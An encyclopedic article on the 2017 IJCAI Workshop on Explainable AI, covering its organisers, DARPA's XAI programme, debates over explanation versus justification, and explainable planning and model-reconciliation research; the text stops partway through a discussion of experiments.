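# The first IJCAI workshop on Explainable AI (Melbourne, August 2017)

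## Who organised the workshop and what it asked for

The IJCAI-17 Workshop on Explainable AI took place on 20 August 2017 at RMIT University in Melbourne. Explainable AI, or XAI, is research on AI systems that can give people understandable reasons for their outputs or actions. Six researchers organised the workshop, four from universities and two from defence laboratories. It was part of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), a general AI conference whose main programme began two days later. The workshop was the first in a series that IJCAI was still hosting in August 2025.

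The workshop's subject, explainable AI, begins with black-box models, which turn inputs into outputs in ways people cannot readily follow. Deep neural networks are the usual example. Such a network passes an input, such as a photograph, through many layers of simple numerical units. Units in the early layers respond to edges and plain shapes, those in later layers to larger structures, and those in the last layers to abstract categories such as "cat". A training procedure, rather than a programmer, produces these responses by making small adjustments to a very large number of numerical weights over many examples. An engineer can print out every weight and still be unable to tell a user why the network classified a particular photograph as a cat.

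Expert systems, which flourished from the 1970s to the early 1990s, had raised the same question in a milder form. They stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on bacterial infections, let a doctor type WHY to see the rule it was currently applying, or HOW to see the rules behind a conclusion. This showed the doctor which rules the program had used but not the medical reasoning that had led an expert to write them, and researchers spent years working to fill that gap. Interest in explanation faded along with expert systems and returned with deep learning, because the most accurate models now had no rules to display. In *Explainable AI*, a paper submitted to the workshop, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) wrote that the term had "regained traction", most visibly in a US defence agency's grant solicitation and in the popular press.

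### The setting at IJCAI-17

IJCAI is the longest-running major conference series across all areas of AI, according to its brochure for the Melbourne meeting, *26th International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence*. The 2017 programme had 660 papers from a record 2,540 submissions, and the premier of Victoria welcomed more than 1,800 participants in a foreword. The conference's breadth mattered for a workshop on explanation because people who train neural networks and people who write planning software mostly publish in different places, and IJCAI takes papers from both.

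The conference's theme was autonomy, roughly the capacity of an AI system to act without a person directing each step. Its organisers wanted debate about the "limits and safeguards" that more autonomous systems would need. When IJCAI announced a special track on the theme, it asked what autonomy might imply for how people and machines interact. Explanation is one possible answer, because someone who has handed a decision to a machine no longer watches every step and needs other grounds for judging when to intervene.

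Thirty-nine workshops ran from 19 to 21 August, the first two days in RMIT's Building 80 in the city centre and the last at the convention centre. The IJCAI schedule lists Explainable AI as workshop 15, on 20 August in room 80.02.02. No other workshop had explanation in its title, but a few covered related subjects. "Goal Reasoning" and "Architectures for Generality & Autonomy" met on 19 August, and "Impedance Matching in Cognitive Partnerships" met on 21 August.

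Anyone in the field could propose a workshop. IJCAI set a deadline of 27 November 2016 and promised decisions by 19 December. Each proposal had to include a planned format, a tentative programme committee, a description of recent related workshops, the organisers' CVs, and a call for papers with a short introduction and a list of topics. IJCAI recommended two to four organisers who did not all work at the same institution, and it looked for people with differing perspectives and active links to likely participants. The Explainable AI workshop had a committee of six, whose members came from six institutions.

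A committee chaired by Daniele Magazzeni, a planning researcher at King's College London, selected the workshops. Magazzeni also gave an invited talk at the Explainable AI workshop and helped to organise its second edition. The committee considered each topic's interest to IJCAI's audience, the quality of the proposal, the organisers' experience and the balance of subjects across the programme. It could also ask the proposers of overlapping workshops to merge them. The kinds of workshop IJCAI said it wanted included cross-disciplinary ones, for groups "unaware of each other's research".

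### The DARPA programme

Much of the new attention to explanation came from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research with possible military uses. DARPA drew up a programme on explainable AI in 2015, according to XAITK, the website of the programme's software toolkit. David Gunning, the programme's manager, presented it at a workshop of the previous IJCAI, in New York in July 2016, and briefed prospective applicants on 11 August. His briefing, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), divided the research into explainable models, the interfaces that present explanations to users, and the psychology of explanation. The funded teams held their kick-off meeting from 9 to 11 May 2017, a little over three months before the Melbourne workshop, and the programme ended in 2021.

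Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence XAI*, a progress report from that November, listed six questions a user might ask a machine-learning system. Two are about a single decision: "Why did you do that?" and why the system did not choose some alternative. The other four are about how the system behaves over many cases, or how to repair it: where it will do well, where it will go wrong, "When can I trust you?", and how to correct a mistake. The user needs those four answers before relying on the system in a new case. Gunning had two kinds of user in mind. One was an analyst who receives recommendations from a system that has searched a large collection of images and video, and who must decide which of them to report. The other was an operator who reviews an autonomous vehicle's account of a simulated mission to decide which tasks to give it next.

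The programme also assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Gunning's charts plotted how well each technique of the day learned against how explainable it was. They ranged from deep learning, which is accurate but opaque, to decision trees, which predict less well but can be read branch by branch. The charts are labelled "notional". They have no dataset behind them and no unit on the explainability axis, so they are good evidence of what DARPA believed but do not show that an explainable model must predict worse. DARPA's stated aim was to escape the trade-off. Some teams would alter deep networks so that they learned features people could recognise. Others would build more structured models, such as causal ones, or treat an existing model as a black box and fit a second, explainable model to its behaviour.

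Eleven teams built explainable systems, and a twelfth, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. That team included William Clancey, who had worked on the expert system MYCIN at Stanford in the 1970s.

### The six organisers

David Aha led the Adaptive Systems Section of the Navy Center for Applied Research in AI, at the US Naval Research Laboratory in Washington. According to a Lehigh University biography, he had joined the laboratory in 1992 and worked on machine learning, case-based reasoning (solving a new problem by adapting the solution to an old one) and goal reasoning, in which an agent reconsiders which goals to pursue. He had also launched the University of California, Irvine's repository of machine-learning datasets. He probably did much of the workshop's practical work, since the address that Miller and colleagues give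 for its 2017 website leads to a personal web space under his initials and surname, and the 2018 site was hosted there too.

Trevor Darrell worked on computer vision and deep learning at the University of California, Berkeley. According to the biography accompanying his invited talk in Melbourne, *Deep Learning for Perception, Action, and Explanation*, he co-directed Berkeley's AI research laboratory and led its DeepDrive consortium with industry. Michael Pazzani was a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Riverside.

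Two of the remaining three worked in Australia. Darryn Reid was at the Defence Science and Technology Group, the research arm of the country's defence department, at its Edinburgh site near Adelaide. His subject on the workshop's speaker list was "Uncertainty, Resource Allocation, and Trust". Claude Sammut, of the University of New South Wales in Sydney, worked on machine learning and robotics. Peter Stone, of the University of Texas at Austin, studied robots and other agents that learn to act together. He also chaired the conference's journal track and was one of two tutors for a session on multiagent learning the day before the workshop.

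Three of the six had roles in the DARPA programme. In the November 2017 report, Gunning lists the leading members of each team. Darrell was principal investigator of the Berkeley team, which planned to make deep networks produce explanations that arise directly from the model and others that take account of what the user believes. Aha was principal investigator for evaluation. His group at the Naval Research Laboratory, which included Pazzani, was to supply the test problems, protocols and baseline systems that DARPA would use to judge the other teams. Reid, Sammut and Stone are not listed, but they could have had smaller roles because the list covers only leading members.

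How far this overlap shaped the workshop is harder to judge. The organisers had to submit their proposal more than five months before the DARPA teams held their kick-off. But Gunning had already been presenting the programme in public for months, including at IJCAI, so anyone proposing a workshop called "Explainable AI" would very likely have known of it. IJCAI's brochure does not list DARPA among the conference sponsors. Aha later wrote *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) with Gunning, the programme's manager. It gave the programme's goal as AI systems that end users can understand and "appropriately" trust. The workshop and the programme shared people and a vocabulary, but this evidence does not establish that DARPA commissioned the workshop or set its agenda.

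### The call for papers

No copy of the 2017 call for papers has been found. The earliest surviving call is for the second workshop, held in Stockholm in July 2018. Magazzeni posted it to mailing lists for planning researchers that April, under the title *IJCAI Workshop on Explainable AI (XAI-18)* (Magazzeni, 2018). Aha and Darrell were again among the organisers, joined by Magazzeni and Patrick Doherty of Linköping University. Quotations below are from the 2018 call unless another year is given.

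The 2018 call seems to have drawn heavily on its predecessor. Two of the organisers were the same, and IJCAI's rules already required the 2017 proposal to include a call with an introduction and topics. Organisers of later editions also reused material. In 2018 they asked prospective authors four questions: how to design explainable models, how user interfaces should communicate decisions, which kinds of interaction to support, and how to measure the quality of an explanation. All four reappear, nearly word for word, in the announcement for the 2025 workshop at IJCAI. The opening paragraph changed more. Miller (2019), in *CFP*, began the 2019 call with people's need to understand and judge decisions, out of concern for "ethics and trust", and his definition of the field did not mention how well a user performs a task. The 2018 definition is therefore a fair guide to what Aha and Darrell had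 in mind around the time of the first workshop, but not to the exact wording of the 2017 call.

Under that definition, an XAI system contains "explanation processes" that give users insight into its models and decisions "with the intent of improving the user's performance on a related ...", so insight alone is not enough. Taken literally, the definition implies an experiment in which two groups do the same task with the same system, but only one group sees the explanations. If both groups do equally well, the explanations have failed, however much people liked them. The workshop's organisers made task performance part of the definition. Gunning's list for DARPA included the same comparison under the heading of task performance, but as one of several measures. The others were how clear and useful users found an explanation, whether they could predict what the system would do, and whether they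 trusted it to the right degree.

They gave two examples. In one, a delivery drone explains to its remote operator why it is operating normally and in which situations it will depart from its usual behaviour, for instance to avoid leaving a fragile package somewhere unsafe. An operator who knows this in advance would not have to investigate every deviation, and so could manage a set of drones better.

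In the other example, a decision aid recommends aggressive surgery and explains why, perhaps by citing the patient's recent health and medical advances, "so that a doctor can provide better care". The test is harder to apply here, because any explanation that persuades the doctor, even a misleading one, will improve care if the recommendation is right and do harm if it is wrong. A good explanation would let the doctor notice a wrong recommendation, but an experiment that used only correct recommendations could not distinguish it from one that merely persuades. The definition doesn't require an explanation to describe accurately how the system reached its decision, so whether the test detects misleading explanations depends on the cases chosen.

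In the surgery example, the definition covers the doctor, who has a task and receives an explanation. It leaves out the patient, and would also leave out someone refused a loan by a bank's software. Neither has a task in this sense, yet both might want reasons and have some claim to them. The organisers mentioned medical and financial decisions as cases in which users need to understand a system before they commit to a risky decision. They chose this emphasis deliberately, noting that other workshops shared their interest in technical methods and that theirs would concentrate on "agent explanation problems, motivated by human-machine teaming needs", in other words on people who work alongside a machine. A separate workshop covered fairness and accountability in machine learning, and the 2018 organisers coordinated with it.

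The organisers set far fewer limits on technique than on purpose. They considered the work urgent because of the growing reliance on learned models, and they singled out deep learning for its "black-box models". But they allowed a system's models to be "learned and/or hand-coded", and they also asked for work on symbolic, logic-based methods. Machine learning is one of ten entries in their list of technologies, along with AI planning (computing a sequence of actions that reaches a goal), commonsense reasoning, cognitive architectures and narrative intelligence. Research on a planner that followed explicit rules throughout clearly fit the workshop but had little place in DARPA's programme, which set out to produce machine-learning techniques.

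The list of applications is just as mixed, with thirteen entries that include recommender systems, intelligent tutoring, computer games, image captioning and autonomous control. It also includes "after action reporting", a military term for reviewing a mission afterwards. The operator in Gunning's autonomy problem was to receive explanations this way. The organisers directed authors to cognitive science, human factors and psycholinguistics for help with the four questions.

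Authors could submit a long paper of six pages or a short one of four, plus a page for references, in IJCAI's format. The deadline was 18 May, a month after Magazzeni's posting, and reviewers had eleven days after that. Accepted papers went on the workshop's website rather than into formal proceedings. This suits position papers and unfinished work, since authors can usually publish a fuller version elsewhere later, but the record then depends on one web page and whatever copies the authors keep.

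## What counts as an explanation, and for whom

The organisers, at least in their 2018 definition of XAI, judged explanations by whether users then did better at a task. They did not specify what an explanation had to contain. Biran and Cotton's (2017) survey in the workshop's proceedings, *Explanation and justification in machine learning*, supplied some of the missing vocabulary.

### Explaining a decision and justifying it

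Biran and Cotton call a system interpretable if a person can understand its operations, "either through introspection or through a produced explanation" (quoted in Beisbart and Räz, 2022, *Philosophy of science at sea*). A person may inspect the system directly, as with a short decision tree, or rely on an explanation that a program supplies. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, attributes a different definition to Biran and Cotton's survey: "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision".

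The two definitions set slightly different requirements. Understanding the operations of a deep network means understanding the whole network, while the cause of one decision might be a single fact about the case. Miller's version also treats interpretability as a matter of degree that depends on the observer, so the same model can be interpretable to an engineer but not to a customer. Later authors disagree about how the two definitions relate. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of AI-assisted decision making, presents Miller's definition as an adaptation of Biran and Cotton's, while *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) lists them as separate definitions.

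The survey also distinguishes explanation from justification. As Miller reports it, a justification gives the reasons a decision is good and need not describe how the system reached it.

Suppose a bank uses a model that adds up weighted facts about each loan applicant. It refuses Anna a loan because her score falls below the cut-off, mainly due to her postcode. Telling her this would be an explanation. The bank might instead tell her that the repayments would take half her income, and that borrowers in that position often default. That would be a justification, and perhaps a sound one, even if the model gave repayments almost no weight. Anna would learn from it why a refusal is reasonable, but not that she would have got the loan if she lived two streets away, which she would need to know in order to complain.

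Beisbart and Räz argue that people who claim a right to an explanation of an automated decision mostly want the reasons that justify it. They add that giving those reasons also requires some explanation of the decision, though not a full account of the software. Anna's case suggests why that explanation matters, because unless someone checks the bank's stated reasons against the model, nobody can tell whether they had anything to do with the refusal.

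Biran and McKeown (2017) made a practical argument for justification in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, a paper in the main IJCAI programme that year. They point out that with old expert systems, showing the user the rules was often enough. With machine learning, explaining a prediction no longer justifies it, because a user who is not a statistician will not understand the model even when it is fully visible. They therefore wanted a short, plain-language account of the evidence behind a prediction rather than an account of the model.

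Their method starts from a linear model, which multiplies each feature of a case by a learned weight and adds up the results. For each feature, the program computes an effect, which is the weight times the feature's value in this case, and an importance, which is the weight times the feature's average value among training cases of the predicted class. If both are high, the feature is normal evidence. If the importance is high but the effect is low, it is missing evidence, meaning that the model reached its prediction without one of the usual grounds. In Anna's case, missed payments might usually weigh heavily towards refusal, and a loan officer who read that she had missed none would have a reason to look again. The program drops features that are low on both counts and uses templates to turn the rest into sentences. Such a justification cannot cite repayments that the model ignored, so it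 is stricter than the definition requires.

Biran and McKeown tested the method on 33 people recruited online, who answered 1,948 questions about whether to buy or avoid an anonymous stock. Some saw only a classifier's prediction of whether the price would rise over ten business days. Others also saw a chart of the main features, a written justification, or both. With both, the share of correct choices rose from 23.9% to 32.2%, and satisfaction rose from 2.54 to 3.38 on a five-point scale. Agreement with the classifier fell from 85% to 81%, which they took as a sign that the justifications helped people notice when the classifier was wrong.

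This is close to the kind of experiment required by the organisers' definition, but the result is weaker than it looks. The published precision and recall imply that about 79% of the stocks shown went up, so anyone who bought them all would have beaten every group. Even among people who saw both text and chart, only 68% of the stocks they chose rose, and some of their gain came from buying more often in a rising market.

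*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes the survey as a short, early collection of concepts, concerned mainly with explanations of single predictions. The survey covers rule-based systems and Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of one fact depends on others. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review for the DARPA programme, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) say that the survey separates models that a machine can interpret from models that a person can.

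Biran and McKeown's account of earlier research shows how scattered it was. Builders of expert systems treated explanation as a matter of system design. Machine-learning researchers drew charts to help other experts check a model, or worked out how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Some of their methods worked on any model, for instance by removing a feature to see whether the prediction changed, or by fitting a simple model to the complex one's behaviour around a single case. People who built recommender systems asked ordinary users which explanations they liked. In a study of film recommendations from 2000, users preferred simple explanations, such as the presence of a favourite actor, and rated some detailed ones, including a statement of the system's confidence, as worse than no explanation.

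### Researchers building for themselves

That last result counts against the assumption that a more complete explanation is a better one, and a similar worry motivated the workshop paper by Miller and colleagues. Miller and Liz Sonenberg were computer scientists at the University of Melbourne, and Piers Howe was in its school of psychology. Their subtitle, "Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum", adapts the title of a book by the software designer Alan Cooper, who blamed badly designed software on programmers who design for people like themselves. They argued that explainable AI risked the same problem, because the people who understand a model best were deciding what counted as a good explanation of it, and they are poor judges of what would help someone who does not understand it. They proposed building on what philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists already know about explanation,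 and then testing the results on people.

To see whether researchers were doing this, Miller and colleagues looked at a list of related papers on the workshop's website. The organisers had asked people to send in papers, and the list had 23 entries on 16 May 2017. Miller and colleagues set aside one, a survey by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, because it summarised the research they wanted others to read. They judged 17 of the remaining 22 to be about explainable AI and five to be off topic.

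Each paper then got two scores. The "data driven" score was 1 if the paper cited at least one suitable social science work on explanation, and 2 if it also described an explanation-generating algorithm derived from such work. A suitable work had human explanation as a main topic, was based on experiments with people, and either appeared outside computer science or added to the general understanding of explanation. The "validation" score was 1 if the paper evaluated its own system with data from human behavioural studies, and 0 otherwise.

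| The 17 on-topic papers | Number |
|---|---|
| Cited no suitable social science (score 0) | 11 |
| Cited some (score 1) | 4 |
| Built an algorithm on it (score 2) | 1 |
| Unclear, because the scorers could not find a reference | 1 |
| Evaluated with human data | 4 |
| Not evaluated with human data | 10 |
| Evaluation not applicable (reviews and position papers) | 3 |

Miller and colleagues concluded that only four on-topic papers referred to relevant social science, though their table shows five, and that only one of these truly built on it. The paper with the top score is a survey of explanation in case-based reasoning, which seems inconsistent with a criterion that requires an algorithm. Miller and colleagues did not remark that, by their paper-by-paper scores, no on-topic paper both cited research on how people explain and reported testing its explanations on people. Four papers reported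 such tests, and five others cited the research.

Miller and colleagues called the exercise a light scan, "merely illustrative" and far from comprehensive, though they thought it matched their wider reading. They defended the list by noting that the community had compiled it without their input. They did not treat a low score as a sign of poor work, and they called the work of Marco Ribeiro and colleagues remarkable even though it scored 0 for social science. Ribeiro's group, whose method fits a simple model around a single prediction, had learned what users need through its own experiments. Miller and colleagues also accepted that early research could use cheaper substitutes for human studies.

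Using a list that others had drawn up kept them from picking only papers that suited their case, but the list reflected what people close to the workshop thought worth reading. Six of the 23 papers had an announced speaker among their authors. The papers also date from 1991 to 2017, so they are an uneven guide to what researchers were "currently" doing. Of the ten from 2016 and 2017, all on topic, three cited suitable social science, and two of the eight with something to evaluate used human data. Those proportions are close to those for the whole list, which helps the argument a little. But even if the 17 papers had been a random sample, five out of 17 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about a tenth to over a half.

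Citations are also an indirect measure of whether researchers design explanations for users. A researcher might cite a psychologist and still ignore users, or design carefully for users without citing one, as Ribeiro did. The scan makes it believable that the two fields had little contact, but it doesn't establish that most AI researchers were building explanations for themselves, which remained a judgement from experience.

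### How people explain things to each other

The rest of the paper is a short guide to what the authors thought AI researchers were missing, starting with contrastive questions. When people ask why something happened, they nearly always want to know why it happened rather than something else they had in mind, which philosophers call the foil. If someone asks why Mr Jones opened the window, "because he was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving it shut. It is useless when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because the heat would explain that equally well. It also fails if the questioner wants to know why Ms Smith, who was sitting closer, did not open it.

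Anna's question about her loan works the same way. If she means "why refuse me rather than lend?", the answer concerns her score and the cut-off. If she means "why refuse me and not my sister, who earns the same?", the answer concerns the differences between their applications, not her income. The philosopher Peter Lipton had argued that this makes explaining easier, since one need only find the difference between two cases and not every cause of either. But people seldom state the foil, so a program has to ask or guess.

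People also rarely give or expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes and leave the listener to fill in the rest. They tend to pick causes close to the event, though they will go further back to reach a human action or something abnormal. When they imagine how things could have gone differently, they change what was recent, unusual or under someone's control. Miller and colleagues pointed out that computers often can't check every cause in a long chain, and that a program that skipped the events people skip would save work and still meet their expectations.

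For behaviour, they recommended the psychologist Bertram Malle's account, in which people explain what others do through beliefs, desires, intentions and traits. When an action fails, people more often mention a condition that did not hold. That vocabulary is close to the one AI planners already use to represent goals and actions. They also wanted explanations to follow the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of ordinary conversation: say what you believe, say no more than necessary, keep to what is relevant, and say it well. They warned against two older theories that AI papers still used, because later research had found serious faults in both. One treats explanation as logical deduction, and the other attributes an effect to whatever varies with it.

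Their findings on how people judge explanations are harder to turn into advice. People care more about whether a stated cause is useful and relevant than about whether it is probably true. They prefer explanations that are simple, general and consistent with their beliefs, and Lombrozo found that they favour simple explanations over likelier ones more than they should. Miller and colleagues suggested making these preferences objectives for explanatory systems, since a simpler explanation might do more to establish trust "if this is the primary goal". But a bank that wants Anna to accept her refusal quietly could use the same finding. Research on what people find convincing accurately describes their biases too, and a system built to satisfy those biases may make users more confident without making them better at catching its mistakes. Testing explanations on people is easier to justify than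 copying how people explain, provided that the tests measure something besides approval.

### Why someone wants an explanation

Raymond Sheh, a roboticist at Curtin University, opened the workshop with a talk called "Why Explain?". In his abstract, he proposed classifying approaches to XAI by why someone needs an explanation. He hoped this would give researchers a common framework and help the public say what they wanted when they demanded explanations and understand the ones they got. According to the Intelligent Robots Group, which Sheh founded at Curtin, he presented a preliminary set of categories that matched the needs of users and applications to what particular learning techniques can provide, including neural networks, decision trees and support vector machines.

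A rescue robot that refuses to cross a pile of rubble shows why the match matters (the example is not Sheh's). Its operator needs to decide quickly whether to override it. An engineer examining the robot after an accident wants the actual steps that led to the decision. A public inquiry may mostly want to know whether the decision was reasonable, which calls for a justification. If the robot uses a decision tree, the engineer can read the exact tests it applied, but a neural network contains no such list, and a second model fitted to its behaviour would provide only an approximation. If the engineer's need is the most pressing, the designers should know that before they choose a learning technique, rather than look for an explanation method once the robot is in service.

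Sheh's *Different XAI for different HRI* (2017), a short paper on human-robot interaction, set out a categorisation with the same two sides as the talk: the requirements of users and applications, and the capabilities of techniques. The categories themselves may differ, since the paper is about robots, whereas the talk addressed XAI at large and the public's demands, and the Curtin group called the talk's version preliminary. The group credited the discussions that followed the talk with shaping much of its later work. By 2018, in a paper by Sheh and Monteath, the taxonomy included "rationalization" explanations, which Mueller and colleagues report are useful for detecting faults. Another of Sheh's 2017 papers, on robots that answer "Why did you do that?", was on the workshop's reading list, and Miller and colleagues gave it zero on both scores.

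Sheh's approach also limits where their advice applies. Someone asking a casual question may well want only one or two causes, but an engineer looking for a fault wants all of them, including the dull ones. Miller accepted a similar limit in his longer work, which concentrates on "everyday" explanations of why a particular thing happened.

### Later work on the same questions

That longer work, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, first appeared in June 2017, two months before the workshop, and the short paper refers readers to it throughout. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from the social sciences and identified four findings that he thought most AI researchers did not know. Two of them, that explanations are contrastive and that people select causes, are in the workshop paper. The third is that citing probabilities rarely satisfies people. Telling Anna that 80% of applicants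 like her default is a poor explanation unless she also hears why they default. The fourth is that explanation is social, and people base their explanations on what they think the listener already believes. Miller concluded that explainable AI was a problem of interaction between people and machines, which "more AI" would not solve by itself. He also repeated the complaint about the inmates, though he described the reading-list exercise as "a small sample".

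Mueller and colleagues, who belonged to the DARPA programme's psychology team, included both workshop papers in their table of key works and summarised the complaint as researchers building XAI systems for developers and not for users. They asked AI researchers to report their experiments as psychologists do, describing participants, procedures, measures and control conditions.

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) widened the question of whom explanations are for by asking whether researchers' explanations were of any use to "affected parties, regulators, and other non-insiders" who might want to contest a decision. The organisers' definition had left out this group, which includes Anna. Beisbart and Räz repeated the complaint about neglected disciplines in 2022, finding that technical research on interpretability still lacked a conceptual foundation and made little contact with philosophy,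 psychology or cognitive science.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models*, a recent paper, responds to the same dissatisfaction differently, by replacing the informal definitions with a mathematical one. Roughly, a model is interpretable to a person who can arrive at the same result as the model when given the same input. The paper argues that this condition covers both Biran and Cotton's definition and Miller's. One advantage is that researchers could test whether a model meets it by giving people new cases and asking them what the model will do. The definition does not deal with justification, since Anna could learn to predict the bank's refusals perfectly and still think them unfair.

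*Position* (2026), whose full title includes the claim that explainability research "must prioritize foundations over ad-hoc methods", includes a survey of 43 researchers and practitioners. Eighteen used models that people can interpret directly, and nine of those used nothing else. The other 34 respondents all used methods that explain a model after training, so they had to check whether the explanations reflect what the model does. The nine did not need this check because a directly interpretable model is its own explanation. A study of user satisfaction could not replace the check, since people can be satisfied with an explanation that misdescribes the model.

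## Explaining what a planning system does

A planner works from a model that people can read directly. The model lists the starting situation, the goal, and the available actions, with what each action requires and changes. A warehouse model might state that a robot can load a pallet only if both are at the same shelf, and the warehouse manager could check and correct that line. Planning researchers mostly keep instructions to the planner out of these models. Drew McDermott, who helped design PDDL, the field's standard modelling language, said models should contain "axioms, not advice".

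The resulting plans can still be baffling. A planner may try thousands of action sequences, and many planners use a simplified version of the problem to estimate the distance to the goal and choose what to try next. People do not solve problems this way, so they would learn very little from an accurate account of the search.

In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), all of King's College London, looked for explanations that don't describe the planner's search. They noted that the DARPA programme was mainly about machine learning, and argued that planning was well placed to meet the same needs. Most planners make repeatable choices for reasons that at least their programmers can trace, so it seemed plausible that some of those reasons could be explained in terms users would understand. Magazzeni also gave an invited talk at the workshop under the same title.

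### Six questions for a planner

Fox and colleagues reasoned that someone who asks for an explanation wants knowledge that they lack and believe the system has. A true answer therefore fails if it tells the questioner nothing new. Fox and colleagues listed six questions. The table shows what would and would not answer each one, though they only implied some of the inadequate answers.

| Question | Inadequate answer | Adequate answer |
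|---|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | "Because it got me closer to the goal", or the steps of the search | The later action that this one makes possible, if the user could not easily see it |
| Why didn't you do something else, which I would have done? | The planner's internal score for the alternative | A demonstration that the alternative leads to no valid plan, or to one that is no better |
| Why is your plan more efficient, safer or cheaper than mine? | An appeal to some other measure on which the user's plan also wins | A comparison on the user's measure, or a statement that the planner used another, on which its plan is better |
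| Why can't you do that? | A bare proof that no plan exists | The action's unmet requirement, or a short argument for why the goal is out of reach |
| Why do I need to replan now? | A report that something unexpected has happened | The fact that the rest of the plan depends on and that no longer holds |
| Why do I not need to replan? | Replanning anyway | A demonstration that the surprise does not affect the rest of the plan, or that the plan allowed for it |

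The question "Why did you do that?" is harder to answer than it seems. In a long plan, the user may not see how an early action supports a later one. Fox and colleagues described a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon because demand would be too high to allow the change during the evening peak. In a short plan the user can see such links, so the question usually means "I would have done something else", which fits people's general preference for contrastive explanations.

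### Testing a user's suggestion

Fox and colleagues proposed answering a user who would have chosen a different action by running the plan up to the disputed point, inserting the user's action, and having the planner continue from there. The user can then compare the two plans. However, the planner may undo the user's action and return to its original plan. Forbidding it to revisit the disputed state helps only partly, because it can rejoin the original plan a few steps later. In that case, the explanation can give the cost of each route up to the point where they meet.

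Their worked example uses a variant of this method, in which they remove the action the user questions and plan again from the start. Two rovers must send back an image and data on a rock and a soil sample. In the planner's first plan, which takes 53.003 time units, Rover0 samples the rock at waypoint 0 and transmits the result, and Rover1 does the rest.

1. The user asks why Rover0 took the rock sample. "So that it can send the data later" is true but useless, because the plan has only twelve steps and the user can see that.
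2. Only the two rovers could have taken the sample, so the user probably wants to know why Rover1 didn't.
3. Fox and colleagues delete Rover0's sampling action from the model. The planner finds a second plan, in which Rover1 does everything and the mission takes 63.006 units.
4. The second plan is ten units longer, so the answer is that the user's suggestion makes the plan worse.

The timetables show where the ten units come from. In the first plan, Rover0 transmits its rock data mostly while Rover1 is travelling, but in the second, Rover1 transmits the data after everything else.

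The user might next ask why Rover1 does everything in the second plan. When Fox and colleagues required Rover0 to take some part, the planner had it drive to waypoint 0 and do nothing there. When they required it to achieve one of the mission's goals, the planner found no plan. This is because Rover0 cannot reach the soil sample and only Rover1 carries a camera suited to the image. Fox and colleagues found those facts themselves by reading the model. Their method showed the user that the suggestion was worse, and by how much, but not why.

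A second example concerned the question "Why do I need to replan now?" ROSPlan, software that keeps a list of the facts its current plan depends on, was controlling an underwater vehicle as it inspected a structure. At time 215 the vehicle observed that two waypoints were not connected, but the plan needed them to be connected at time 401. The software flagged the change immediately and could identify the broken condition and the later action it would prevent.

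Fox and colleagues demonstrated only these two cases, and in the rover case they partly rewrote the model by hand. For the other questions, they pointed to existing work that might help, such as a program that checks plans against different measures, methods for proving that no plan exists, and research on timing constraints. They did not test any of the explanations on users, and they said there was no clear way to define a good explanation.

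### The agent's model and the user's

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), started instead from what the user believes about the agent. His invited talk distinguished the agent's own model, M, from the human partner's mental model of the agent, M_h. The agent plans with M, but the person judges its behaviour by M_h, so a sensible plan can look foolish where the two models differ.

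Kambhampati offered two remedies. The agent can behave as M_h predicts, which he called explicability, or give the person information that brings M_h closer to M, which he called explanation. According to slides from his *AAAI Presidential Address*, the drawback of explicability is that the agent accepts a plan that is worse by its own model.

Suppose a hospital robot can deliver medicine by a short corridor or a long one. The short corridor's floor is wet, so the robot would have to drive slowly there. A nurse who doesn't know this sees the robot take the long corridor.

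| Delivery time in minutes | Short corridor | Long corridor |
|---|---|---|
| M, the robot's model | 11 | 8 |
| M_h, the nurse's model of the robot | 5 | 8 |
| M_h after the nurse learns that the floor is wet | 11 | 8 |

Under M_h, the nurse's model, the robot wastes three minutes by taking the long corridor. The robot could take the short corridor, which would be explicable to her but would actually take three minutes longer. Or it could tell her about the floor, so that the long corridor makes sense to her too.

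Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, gave the second remedy a formal definition. Kambhampati was a co-author, and the paper appeared in the main IJCAI-17 programme. Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π according to model M, and C*(M) the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. A plan that cannot work has infinite cost. The robot's plan is optimal in its own model, so C(π, M) = C*(M), but it needs explaining because C(π, M_h) > C*(M_h). An explanation is a set of corrections, all consistent with M, that turn M_h into a new model M_h′. It is complete if

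C(π, M_h′) = C*(M_h′)

After the corrections, no plan looks better to the person than the robot's. In the hospital, both sides equal 8 once the nurse knows about the floor. If M also includes an out-of-order lift that affects neither route, the robot can leave that out of its explanation.

Chakraborti and colleagues therefore searched for the smallest complete explanation. Their program starts from M_h and tries single corrections, then larger combinations, until the robot's plan is optimal in the corrected model. An explanation found this way can stop working when the user learns more, as they showed with Fetch, a robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A user who knows none of this sees no reason for the tucking, and learning that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to justify it. But if the user later learns that moving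 also requires a lowered torso, the plan looks wrong again, because the user now expects a separate lowering action. To remain valid after such discoveries, the explanation must include both that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it.

### Tests on computers and on people

The experiments in the 2017 paper measured the size of explanations and the time needed to compute them. Chakraborti and colleagues created artificial "human" models by randomly deleting requirements and effects from three standard planning problems. With ten differences between the models, the smallest complete explanation had two or three facts in a block-stacking problem and one or two in a rover problem. In a logistics problem with five differences, it had four or five, so the user still had to be told nearly every difference.

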